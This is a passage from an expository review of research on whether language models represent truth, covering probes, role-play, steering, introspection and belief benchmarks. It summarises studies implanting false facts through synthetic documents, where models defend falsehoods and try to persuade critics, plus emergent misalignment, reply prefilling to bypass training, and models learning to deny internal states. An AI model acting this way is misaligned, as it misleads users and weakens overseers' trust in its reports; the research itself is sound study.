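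Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part well, but raised the probe's truth scores for false statements the character would have accepted by only 0.05. Telling the model in a prompt whom to play also changed its representations little. Still, with both methods and for all 15 characters, scores for the falsehoods the character would have accepted rose more, or fell less, than scores for other falsehoods. But after fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the period would also have accepted.

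A method that trains a character's outlook more thoroughly had a larger effect, moving the accepted falsehoods by 0.12. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. It moved false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, 0.28 towards the true end. So two models can both say false things convincingly but represent them quite differently.

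These results may differ from Lampinen and colleagues' because of how openly the model is pretending. An instruction to play Darwin in 1882 makes the pretence explicit, as a science-fiction story does, but the chatbot that called itself a god was apparently speaking for itself. The studies also used different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues read their probes at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer. The probe position is probably not the main reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn. A direct test would be to replay the chakra conversation to one model twice, once with an opening line saying that it is a scene from a play. If open pretence makes the difference, the representations should flip only without that line.

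### Measuring the effect of a text

A conversation is only one kind of context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied what happens when a model judges a statement alongside a relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They told each of four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to write a reply supporting the statement and another refuting it. One of these replies is true and the other false. The truth vector v for the statement is the model's activations just before the true reply minus its activations just before the false one. The researchers calculated this vector in every layer, both with the text (v₁) and without it (v₀), and compared the two:

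cos θ = (v₁ · v₀) / (|v₁| × |v₀|)

relative magnitude = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

The angle θ measures how far the text turns the vector. The relative magnitude is above 1 if the text moves the activations for the true and false replies further apart. Suppose a layer had only two entries, with v₀ = (2, 0) and v₁ = (2, 2). The product v₁ · v₀ is 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4, and the lengths are 2.83 and 2, so cos θ is 4 / 5.66 = 0.71 and θ is 45°. The relative magnitude is 8 / 4 = 2.

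In the early layers the vectors were nearly at right angles, but this may mean little, since probes could hardly distinguish true from false there. The angle fell sharply in the middle layers, then levelled off or rose again in the later ones. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model was supposed to have learned in training than when the text agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, the relative magnitude was between 1.01 and 1.34 across eight sets of statements. Because the lengths are squared, even 1.34 corresponds to a vector only about 16% longer. Results for the other models were more mixed.

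Much of this may not concern truth. If the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false", both vectors would have pointed the opposite way, but the angle between them and their relative magnitude would have been the same. The measures could therefore just as well describe how a text changes the difference between agreeing with a statement and disagreeing with it. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along the vectors reliably flips a model's output, but steering along a vector for agreement might do the same.

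### Changing what counts as true

People can suppose that something is true without losing track of everything else they know. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models for a similar ability using P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). This method draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a rational person's established beliefs survive small, justified changes in the evidence.

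The study used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's true, false and made-up statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". It then treated either the made-up or the fictional statements as true and counted how many actually true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were no longer classified as true.

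They did this in two ways. In the probe version, they relabelled the made-up or fictional statements as true and retrained the probe. In the prompt version, they put 100 such statements before a question asking whether the statement about Surat was true, false or neither. The table gives the percentage of true test statements that were no longer judged true, across all the models.

| Version and statements treated as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
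|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, made-up | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| Probe, fictional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt, made-up | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompt, fictional | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |

In every case, reclassifying made-up statements disrupted the classification of other statements more than reclassifying fictional ones did. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Fictional places such as Bikini Bottom had probably appeared in the models' training data, and the models' activations for fictional statements were well separated from those for factual ones. Activations for made-up statements were closer to the factual ones, which made it harder to reclassify the made-up statements without affecting others.

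In the probe version, only the boundary drawn by the researchers' classifier moves. The activations for the Surat statement are identical before and after, so this version doesn't show a change in the model. The prompt version does test the models, and the table understates their losses because they called only 61% of the true city statements true to begin with. After reading the made-up statements, they stopped calling 59% of those true. Dies and colleagues didn't test the effect of 100 ordinary sentences, though, and some of the loss may come from putting any long list in front of a question. Still, reading a hundred sentences about imaginary towns would not usually make a person unsure where Surat is.

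### What Anna believes and what is so

A model may also have to keep a character's belief separate from the facts within a single text. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small components of a model's activations from one text into its processing of another and checked whether its answer changed.

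One component held the colour. The researchers chose it because it affected what the model said Anna thought, but it affected what the model said about the real cup almost as strongly. Another component, at the end of the question, selected which colour the model gave. Copying this component from a text about a different object always switched the answer between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna thought it was, and never carried over the other object's colour. Removing it for questions about belief reduced the accuracy of one model, OLMo-2, from 96% to 0%.

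The experiments are careful, but the evidence is narrow. The paper is a preprint covering models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a small set of sentence patterns, and one of its control tests failed on the Qwen models. A probe could also distinguish, from the activations at the colour word, whether the colour came from Anna's belief or from reality, so that information is present there, even though the component that holds the colour doesn't do the selecting. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief. The model can't observe the cup, so "reality" in these texts is only what follows the words "In reality".

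A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), suggests that the selecting mechanism isn't specific to belief. In three models with about 3 billion parameters each, a component that switched answers about a hypothetical situation also largely worked for beliefs, paintings and the past. These models seem to treat what Anna believes about a cup in much the same way as what a painting shows of it.

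### A reader of fiction, or no reader at all

A reader of Tolkien can say that Frodo returned to the Shire without believing that the Shire exists. She keeps track of what is true in the story and what each character believes, and she also has her own view of the world. The experiments with Anna's cup suggest that models can keep track of a story and its characters' beliefs in this way. If they also have their own view of the world, then the direction that flipped during the chakra conversation represented what was true according to the speaker, and the model's own view was somewhere else in its activations. If the role-play account is right, there was no such view, and the assistant that says Burundi is south of Rwanda would be one more character, though its statements are more reliable than the god's.

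Sturgeon and colleagues' results are consistent with the comparison with a reader, since their fine-tuned model spoke convincingly in character while their probes still rated the characters' mistakes as closer to false than to true. The opposite-day test is consistent with it too. One direction flipped, but the researchers could still fit another that was meant to hold steady, so a flip in one direction doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the correct answer. The stability of the generic questions is less helpful, because a character who believes in chakras may also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The incomplete recovery after the model's self-criticism counts somewhat against the comparison, because a reader who puts down a novel doesn't remain half convinced by it.

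Researchers could start by training a probe on many role-played conversations, with every statement labelled by whether it is true in the world, and testing whether it stays accurate on characters and topics absent from its training data. But a probe that passed might only have found what the default assistant, which is also a character, would say.

A better test would change a single internal state and see how that affects many characters. Suppose researchers found a state that seemed to represent Burundi as south of Rwanda, and pushed it towards "north". If the state held only the assistant's opinion, the assistant would change its answer, but a Rwandan geography teacher played by the same model would not. If it held the model's own information, both should start saying "north", a character who always lies should switch to "south", and a character who has never heard of Burundi should still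 not know. That pattern would be hard to explain unless the characters all relied on something that belonged to the model. If a thorough search found only states that affected one character at a time, it would be more natural to say that the characters, if anything, have the beliefs.

Even the shared state might not amount to a standard of truth. Shanahan could compare it to an encyclopedia that a company of actors keeps backstage. If someone altered the entry on Burundi, the actors would all give wrong answers, and nothing in the encyclopedia would correct the error.

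## Experiments that alter a model's internal states

Probes can find a state in a language model that differs between true and false statements, but they can't show whether that state affects what the model says, because the rest of the network might not use it. Experiments can test this by changing the state and checking whether the model's output changes. Similarly, you can test whether a thermometer controls the heating by warming it with your hand. If the radiators go off while the room is still cold, the two are connected.

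Mendozza and Søgaard used steering, which alters a model's internal states, to show that truth directions affect the model's later behavior. But a system that treats falsehood as an error should sometimes retract what it has said, and a state can affect a model's next words without ever causing a retraction.

### Taking back an answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied what they call retraction, in which a model gives an answer and then immediately acknowledges, unprompted, that it was wrong. They needed wrong answers that a model had the information to correct, so they asked three open models (from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) questions that tend to produce mistakes. Some questions asked for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others named a little-known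 parent and asked for the famous child.

One answer to the question about New York was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same model where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such follow-up questions contradicted it, and a right answer only if the model answered the follow-up questions correctly. Then they gave the model each remaining question and answer again and let it continue writing.

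The models seldom took a wrong answer back. On the birthplace questions, the Llama model retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On the questions about parents, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. When the models did retract an answer, they were usually right to do so, since between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. (Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often interrupt themselves to take back a step, so these low rates don't carry over to them.)

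A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might represent the answer as false without saying so, or it might represent it as true at that moment. To find out, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to 2,400 general-knowledge questions, none of which involved retraction. On the models' own answers, the probes were poor at predicting whether an answer was right but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure what a model believes at that moment, which can differ from its stored knowledge. For example, a model that correctly gives Hillary Clinton's birthplace in one conversation can, in another, name her as someone born in New York and then represent that answer as correct.

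People, too, can momentarily accept a claim that conflicts with what they have learned. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. This mistake doesn't prove that they have no beliefs.

Yang and Jia then steered the models. Their direction v was the average of the activations for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and they changed the activations h at the last token of an answer to

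h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers. Pushing towards "correct" made them retract almost none. They left the later tokens alone, so everything that followed came from one altered moment.

The steered models did not get better at finding mistakes, however. In one version, the researchers added the word "is" after each answer so that the Llama model couldn't stop there. Pushing towards "incorrect" then raised the share of wrong answers it retracted on the birthplace questions from 57% to 97%, but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong, down from 83%. This is expected, since the steering pushes towards "incorrect" whether or not the answer is wrong. The result shows that the state controls retraction, but not how well the state responds to actual errors.

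Steering also affected whether the models checked their answers. Without steering, Llama stopped writing immediately after 74% of its answers to the birthplace questions. Steering towards "correct" raised this to 99%, and steering towards "incorrect" cut it to almost nothing. When the model continued, it tended to add details such as the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose a mistake. For example, writing that Clinton was born in Chicago would contradict an answer that gave Clinton as someone born elsewhere.

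The extra checking doesn't explain the whole effect, because steering still increased retraction when the added "is" kept the model from stopping. Attention determines how much weight the network gives to each earlier word, and it carries information from those words forward. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the information from a steered run into an unsteered one. On the birthplace questions, copying the weights raised retraction of wrong answers only from 57% to 59%, but copying the information raised it to 98%. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the network represents the answer, rather than by making the network attend to it more.

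It is somewhat unclear what the direction represents. GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in the probes' training data, so a probe might partly have learned to separate answers the tested model would give from answers it wouldn't. Such a probe would classify the model's own mistakes as correct, which is roughly what Yang and Jia found. But they also tested whether the model's uncertainty predicted retraction, and it was a much worse predictor than the probe, so the simplest version of this explanation is probably wrong.

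Retraction is still one of the better candidates for what Bickhard calls system-detectable error. A model can retract an answer without an error message or a complaint from the user, whereas the coding agent needed a failed test to detect its mistake. The model retracts partly because of the network's own internal state, along with the loop that lets it go on writing. But the models did not retract most of the errors in Yang and Jia's collection, even though they had the information to catch them.

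Training can improve the detector. Yang and Jia trained Llama on its own answers, each followed by a label marking it correct or incorrect. Llama then rejected 85% of its wrong answers to new birthplace questions and 90% of those to new questions about parents, though about a fifth of the birthplace answers it rejected were right. Without retraining, its original truth probes also predicted more accurately whether an answer was right. The same steering direction still worked, which suggests that the training had given an existing mechanism better information.

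Even a perfect detector of this kind would only compare an answer with what the model had learned. If the training text had said Clinton was born in New York, there would be no conflict to detect. Bob is in the same position at home without an atlas. He can still catch himself saying something he knows to be false, but he could also go and find an atlas to check what he has learned.

### Implanted facts

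In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and tested how deeply the models believed them. They worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent news in its training data, or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

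They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the best of 20 versions written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to a network's weights. The third was to train the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all set in a world where the claim was true.

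The first group of tests measured generality, or whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A model with the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which should be higher because hotter ovens wear out sooner. With either the instruction or the documents, models used most of the false facts in this way. In one case, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others.

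The second group measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Under this pressure, the models that had only been given an instruction often gave up the claim. Those trained on documents usually defended it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods, and some tried to persuade Claude that the claim was true.

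The third group applied an ordinary truth probe to the network's internal states. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Surprisingly, it did this for claims from an instruction as well as from documents. Its readings were therefore similar in models that soon gave up a claim and in models that kept it, which is a good reason not to rely on a probe alone to find out what a model believes.

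In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from the truth, always testing a probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods. But among the claims implanted through documents, they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. As far as a linear probe could detect, the model represented the missed claims just as it represented real facts.

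Implanted claims lasted when they came from many varied documents and didn't contradict much else the model had learned. Training on paraphrases of the claim worked less well. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the stricter probes may have picked up traces of those words, so detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

The deep implants work much as beliefs are supposed to. They affect how the model does tasks the researchers never trained it on, and they don't depend on particular wording. It is less clear what their robustness implies about whether the model has a standard of truth. A system that treats falsehood as an error might give up a false claim more readily the longer it examines it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found that letting it reason for up to about 1,200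 tokens made almost no difference to whether it kept the implanted claims. In one transcript, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F.

But this stubbornness is compatible with caring about the truth. A cook who had read thousands of books that all said 450°F might not give way to one opponent either. The implanted law of gravity is more revealing, because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. The correct law must have survived somewhere in the network, but the model used it only when looking for errors. We would expect a physicist who caught this mistake in someone else's text to stop making it in her own calculations.

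### Noticing a planted concept

Anyone who has the concept of truth must be able to think about their own beliefs as well as act on them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models have any comparable access to their own states. He inserted concepts into the models' activations and asked the models whether they detected them.

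In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models", Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one, adding the vector in some trials but not others. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

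The order of the reply matters because a model can also infer an injected thought from its own words. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 began by denying that it detected anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and only then reported an injected thought. A reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the text. In the successful trials, the model reported that something was there before its text showed any other sign of the concept.

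A planted vector might simply push a model towards answering yes to any question. Lindsey tried the same vectors with unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Victor Godet ran a similar check on the open model Mistral-22B and got the opposite result. The vectors pushed the model towards yes about as much when it was asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about a planted concept. But Godet later found that a model could detect planted concepts better than chance in a task that had no yes-or-no answer.

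Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with open models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With 500 concepts, Gemma detected about 39% of the injections and made no false claims of detection. The researchers found that, normally, certain features in the later layers make the answer "No" more likely. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, partly different ones for each concept, and these suppress the later features. When the researchers set the most important of the later features back to their normal level, detection fell from about 40% to 10%.

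Gemma didn't have this ability after pre-training alone, when it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Allen AI published versions of Olmo from every stage of training, and these show that its ability appeared after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Nobody had trained the model to detect anything, but this stage seems to have built a mechanism that the pre-trained network largely lacked. That is a bigger change than Shanahan, writing in 2022, expected from further training.

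The same training may also teach models to deny what they could detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false claims of detection rose from zero to 7%. Gemma was most reliable when it answered as the assistant. When the prompt had it write a scene about an AI reporting on itself, it claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there.

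Models detect that something is unusual more easily than they identify what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models can also detect an injected concept, but often make up what it is. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 sometimes detected random vectors, which don't stand for any concept he could identify, and named things like water or Pennsylvania. It also described how an injected thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have invented such details.

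Most importantly, the concept of bread is neither true nor false, so a model that detects it in its activations has not detected that it believes something, let alone that the belief may be mistaken. Lindsey mentions that representations of whole statements could be used instead of single words. For instance, one could have a model read that Burundi is south of Rwanda, push its activations towards "false", and ask it whether what it takes to be true about Africa has changed. If it reported a change before giving any wrong answers about geography, that would be much closer to having a view about its own belief.

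### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, the one most relevant to the question of error, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind, but he wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said they had not meant to say it.

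A model could disown "bread" by rereading the conversation and working out that it was an unlikely reply, or by drawing on a trace of what it had been about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey left the text unchanged and planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it was reading the sentence before the reply. Opus 4.1 then disowned "bread" less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did planting bread after the reply. Whether the model disowned the word therefore depended partly on its own earlier state.

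This has the form that Bickhard asks for. The network's earlier activations anticipate a certain kind of reply, a different kind appears, and the mismatch changes what the model says next. Lindsey suggests that this ability may be useful, because people who want to bypass a model's training often write the beginning of its reply for it.

But the mismatch is between what the model was going to say and what appeared, and a model could notice it without judging whether either is true. A model that was about to write that Burundi is north of Rwanda should then disown the correct answer, "south", if someone else put it there. Yang and Jia's models fit this pattern, since they rarely disowned mistakes they had produced themselves, although they were much smaller than Opus 4.1. To test whether a model checks for truth or only for what it was going to say, researchers could find questions that it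 gets wrong despite having the information to get them right, write the true answer into its reply, and ask whether it meant to say that. If it checks only for what it was going to say, it would disown the true answer.

The mechanism is also probably narrow. The injection worked best just over halfway through the network, while the concepts in the first experiment were easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms, and he finds no evidence of a general mechanism for answering any question about the model's states.

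### Representations a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closer to finding such a faculty. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They drew on a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious, in the sense of being available for speech and reasoning, when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

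Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a network's activations in one layer would change what it says, now or later in the text. If h stands for the activations in that layer and h_final for those in the last layer, then

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h measures how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in the earlier layer changes slightly. W turns last-layer activations into a score for every token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into values that add up to 1. The researchers averaged the derivative over positions in a thousand prompts, which distinguishes a general readiness to say a word from an effect peculiar to one prompt. If a small push raised the score for "bug" by 0.5 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, its average effect would be 0.3.

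The words at the top of the resulting list often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in a piece of code and had flagged suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the representations that a model can report are also ones it uses to reason. They make up only a small part of what the network represents.

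Some readings concern the model's own behavior. After post-training, the lens showed "fictional" while the model was playing a character other than Claude, and "BUT" when someone had started its reply with text that went against its preferences. The lens showed "damn" when the model failed to follow the researchers' instruction not to think of something.

The first of these readings bears on the dispute about role-play. If the model only played characters and had no view of its own, it would have no obvious reason to treat some characters as fictional and not others, as a reader of fiction does. However, the character it doesn't treat as fictional is Claude, and the point of view in these representations is one the assistant acquired in post-training. A defender of the role-play account could say that Claude is simply the main character the model plays.

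The "BUT" may be a small internal objection. The lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, so it may only have detected the model preparing to write "but". Even then, the objection would have started before the model wrote it down. A conflict with the model's preferences prompted this objection. A further experiment could insert a false statement into the model's response and check whether the same word appears, and whether it still appears when the model would have made the false statement itself.

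In its basic form, the lens gives a list of single tokens, which limits what it can show about propositions. The list "Burundi", "Rwanda", "south" fits both the claim that Burundi is south of Rwanda and the claim that Rwanda is south of Burundi. Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases. But to show that a model can reason with propositions in this space, researchers would have to find what distinguishes those two claims, and then show that changing it changes the model's conclusions.

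### What should count as introspection

Shanahan himself thinks that current models can introspect in a minimal sense. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They don't require the model to have special access to that state. On some theories of human introspection, people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's.

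Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition to two cases. In one, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its writing process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini has no way of doing. They reject the report because the most plausible explanation is that Gemini was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

The second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Gemini can't read the setting directly. But when the researchers set it low and asked for an estimate, Gemini pointed out that its recent replies had been consistent and unadventurous, and concluded correctly that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection, since the setting had shaped the text from which Gemini worked out the answer. (With a high setting, Gemini's reply was garbled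 and didn't give the right answer.)

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too lenient. On their definition, introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. They found that models were no better at estimating their own temperature than at estimating other models' temperatures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this privileged access to the way a person knows she is hungry. She can tell without watching what she does, whereas everyone else has to rely on what she does or says.

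Lindsey agrees with Song and colleagues, so he counted only reports that came before the model had mentioned the planted concept. The evidence for other apparent cases of special access is weaker. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are, so a model could predict itself best because it is most similar to itself.

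Another problem is that an intervention can change both a model's state and its report of that state without the report depending on the state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For example, training a model on stories about reckless gamblers might make it take more risks and also teach it to call itself reckless, even if that description doesn't depend on its appetite for risk. They think the strongest existing test against this is whether a model can detect a planted concept, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea that someone has planted something. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components involved in reporting such anomalies also help a trained model report signals that arise in it naturally. It leaves open whether models have privileged access to their own states without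 such training, and suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's reports.

For correcting mistakes, it makes little difference which definition is right. Bob can find an error by rereading his own letter, even if Alice could have found it the same way. The Llama model that wrote down Clinton's birthplace and then took back its answer used information available to any reader of the text. A system could have a standard of truth without knowing more about itself than a reader could learn from its text.

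Privileged access matters when Alice wants to use BOT's reports as evidence of what BOT believes. If BOT bases those reports only on text that she can read too, asking it whether it really believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda tells her nothing she couldn't have worked out from its other answers.

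## Questioning models about belief, confidence and commitment

Alice may still learn a good deal from BOT's other answers. She can tell it what she believes and see whether it distinguishes her belief from the facts. She can also check whether it is right more often when it is more confident, and whether it sticks to an answer when someone pushes it to change it. Researchers have built tests for all three that don't require access to a model's activations. The results are hard to interpret because a model trained on human writing might pass by reproducing what people write, and because people don't always pass either.

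### What Alice believes and what is so

If Davidson was right that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false, a model with beliefs should be able to acknowledge that a user believes something false. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues test this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) with a new benchmark, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). It uses 1,000 statements, half true and half false, in each of 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. One task has the form "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" Another has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as the options. The right answer to the second is "yes" whether or not X is true.

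GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize a false belief that the user had just stated. When a user said she believed that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis, and asked whether she believed it, the model answered that this could not be determined. Across the models in the 2024 study, accuracy on questions about false beliefs was 54.4% when the user described her own belief and about 81% when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else.

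The journal version, published in November 2025, covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. Older models were only slightly worse, at 38.6%. When the belief was attributed to a third person, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, and the older models were 15.5% less accurate.

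James Zou, the senior author, concludes in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models don't yet have a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. But the newer models could report that Mary believed something false, so they probably were able to represent false beliefs and failed to use that ability on the user.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) think the models answer whether X is true instead of the question asked, which would fit this. In one example, the user says she supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, then asks whether she supposes this. Gemma 3 12B pointed out the historical mistakes and answered no.

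They put the question to ten open models with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". With "believe" itself, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". It reversed with "seriously doubt": the models acknowledged doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones. One would expect this from a model that treats "Do I seriously doubt it?" as a question about whether the doubt is justified.

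Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking to the end of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions about false claims that the models answered correctly.

| Expression | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
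| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

A one-sentence ban on fact-checking in the prompt removed most of the errors with verbs like "believe", which is good evidence that the models could do the task. The ban may not account for all of the gain, because the instructions that banned, permitted and required fact-checking all reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. Permission to fact-check raised most of the scores a little, but the instruction to fact-check lowered them even though it contained the same reminder.

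The averages also hide large differences between models. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B 93%, and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B 33%. When told not to fact-check, the Qwen model acknowledged 96%. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so their results don't show how the leading commercial systems would do.

They also tried to stop the fact-checking by making the model attend less to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to say whether the claims were true. It made little difference or did slight harm in the other nine models, so attention to the claim is at most part of the explanation.

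Some of the models' "errors" are arguably correct. People normally use "remember" only for things that happened. If Alice says she vaguely remembers that Burundi won the World Cup, Bob could reasonably tell her that she doesn't. This might explain some of the large gap with "vaguely remember", but not the gap with "am certain", since people are often certain of falsehoods. Most adults would presumably pass the version with "believe" if they took the question literally, but some would wonder why they were being asked and take it as an invitation to comment on the belief.

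Passing this task is very weak evidence of a concept of truth. A program that answers yes whenever the question repeats the statement would get every question right without representing anyone's belief. A harder version would require the model to reason from the false belief. For example, it could ask which direction Alice will drive from Kigali to reach Burundi if she thinks Burundi is north of Rwanda. A model could still draw on the many stories in its training text about people who act on mistakes, so the scenario would have to be unlike those stories.

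When these models fail, many of them bring up whether a claim is true, though nobody has asked. This bears on Shanahan's second claim, that a model has no notion of truth, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models treat true and false sentences alike. It still falls short of a standard of truth, because the models are checking the user's statement against what they have learned, and the test doesn't show whether they would check their own statements.

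### Confidence and correctness

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same idea to models. Suppose BOT answers 100 geography questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. To get the calibration error, take the difference between accuracy and confidence in each group and weight it by the group's share of the questions:

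calibration error = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

BOT is overconfident in its first group and perfectly calibrated in its second. It got 72 answers right altogether, so it could have had zero calibration error by claiming 72% confidence in every answer, but its confidence would then have been useless for deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

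Imitation can explain good calibration quite easily, because training on text rewards it. Suppose 70% of the texts that ask a certain question give one answer and 30% give another. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. If it gives the first answer probability p, its average penalty is

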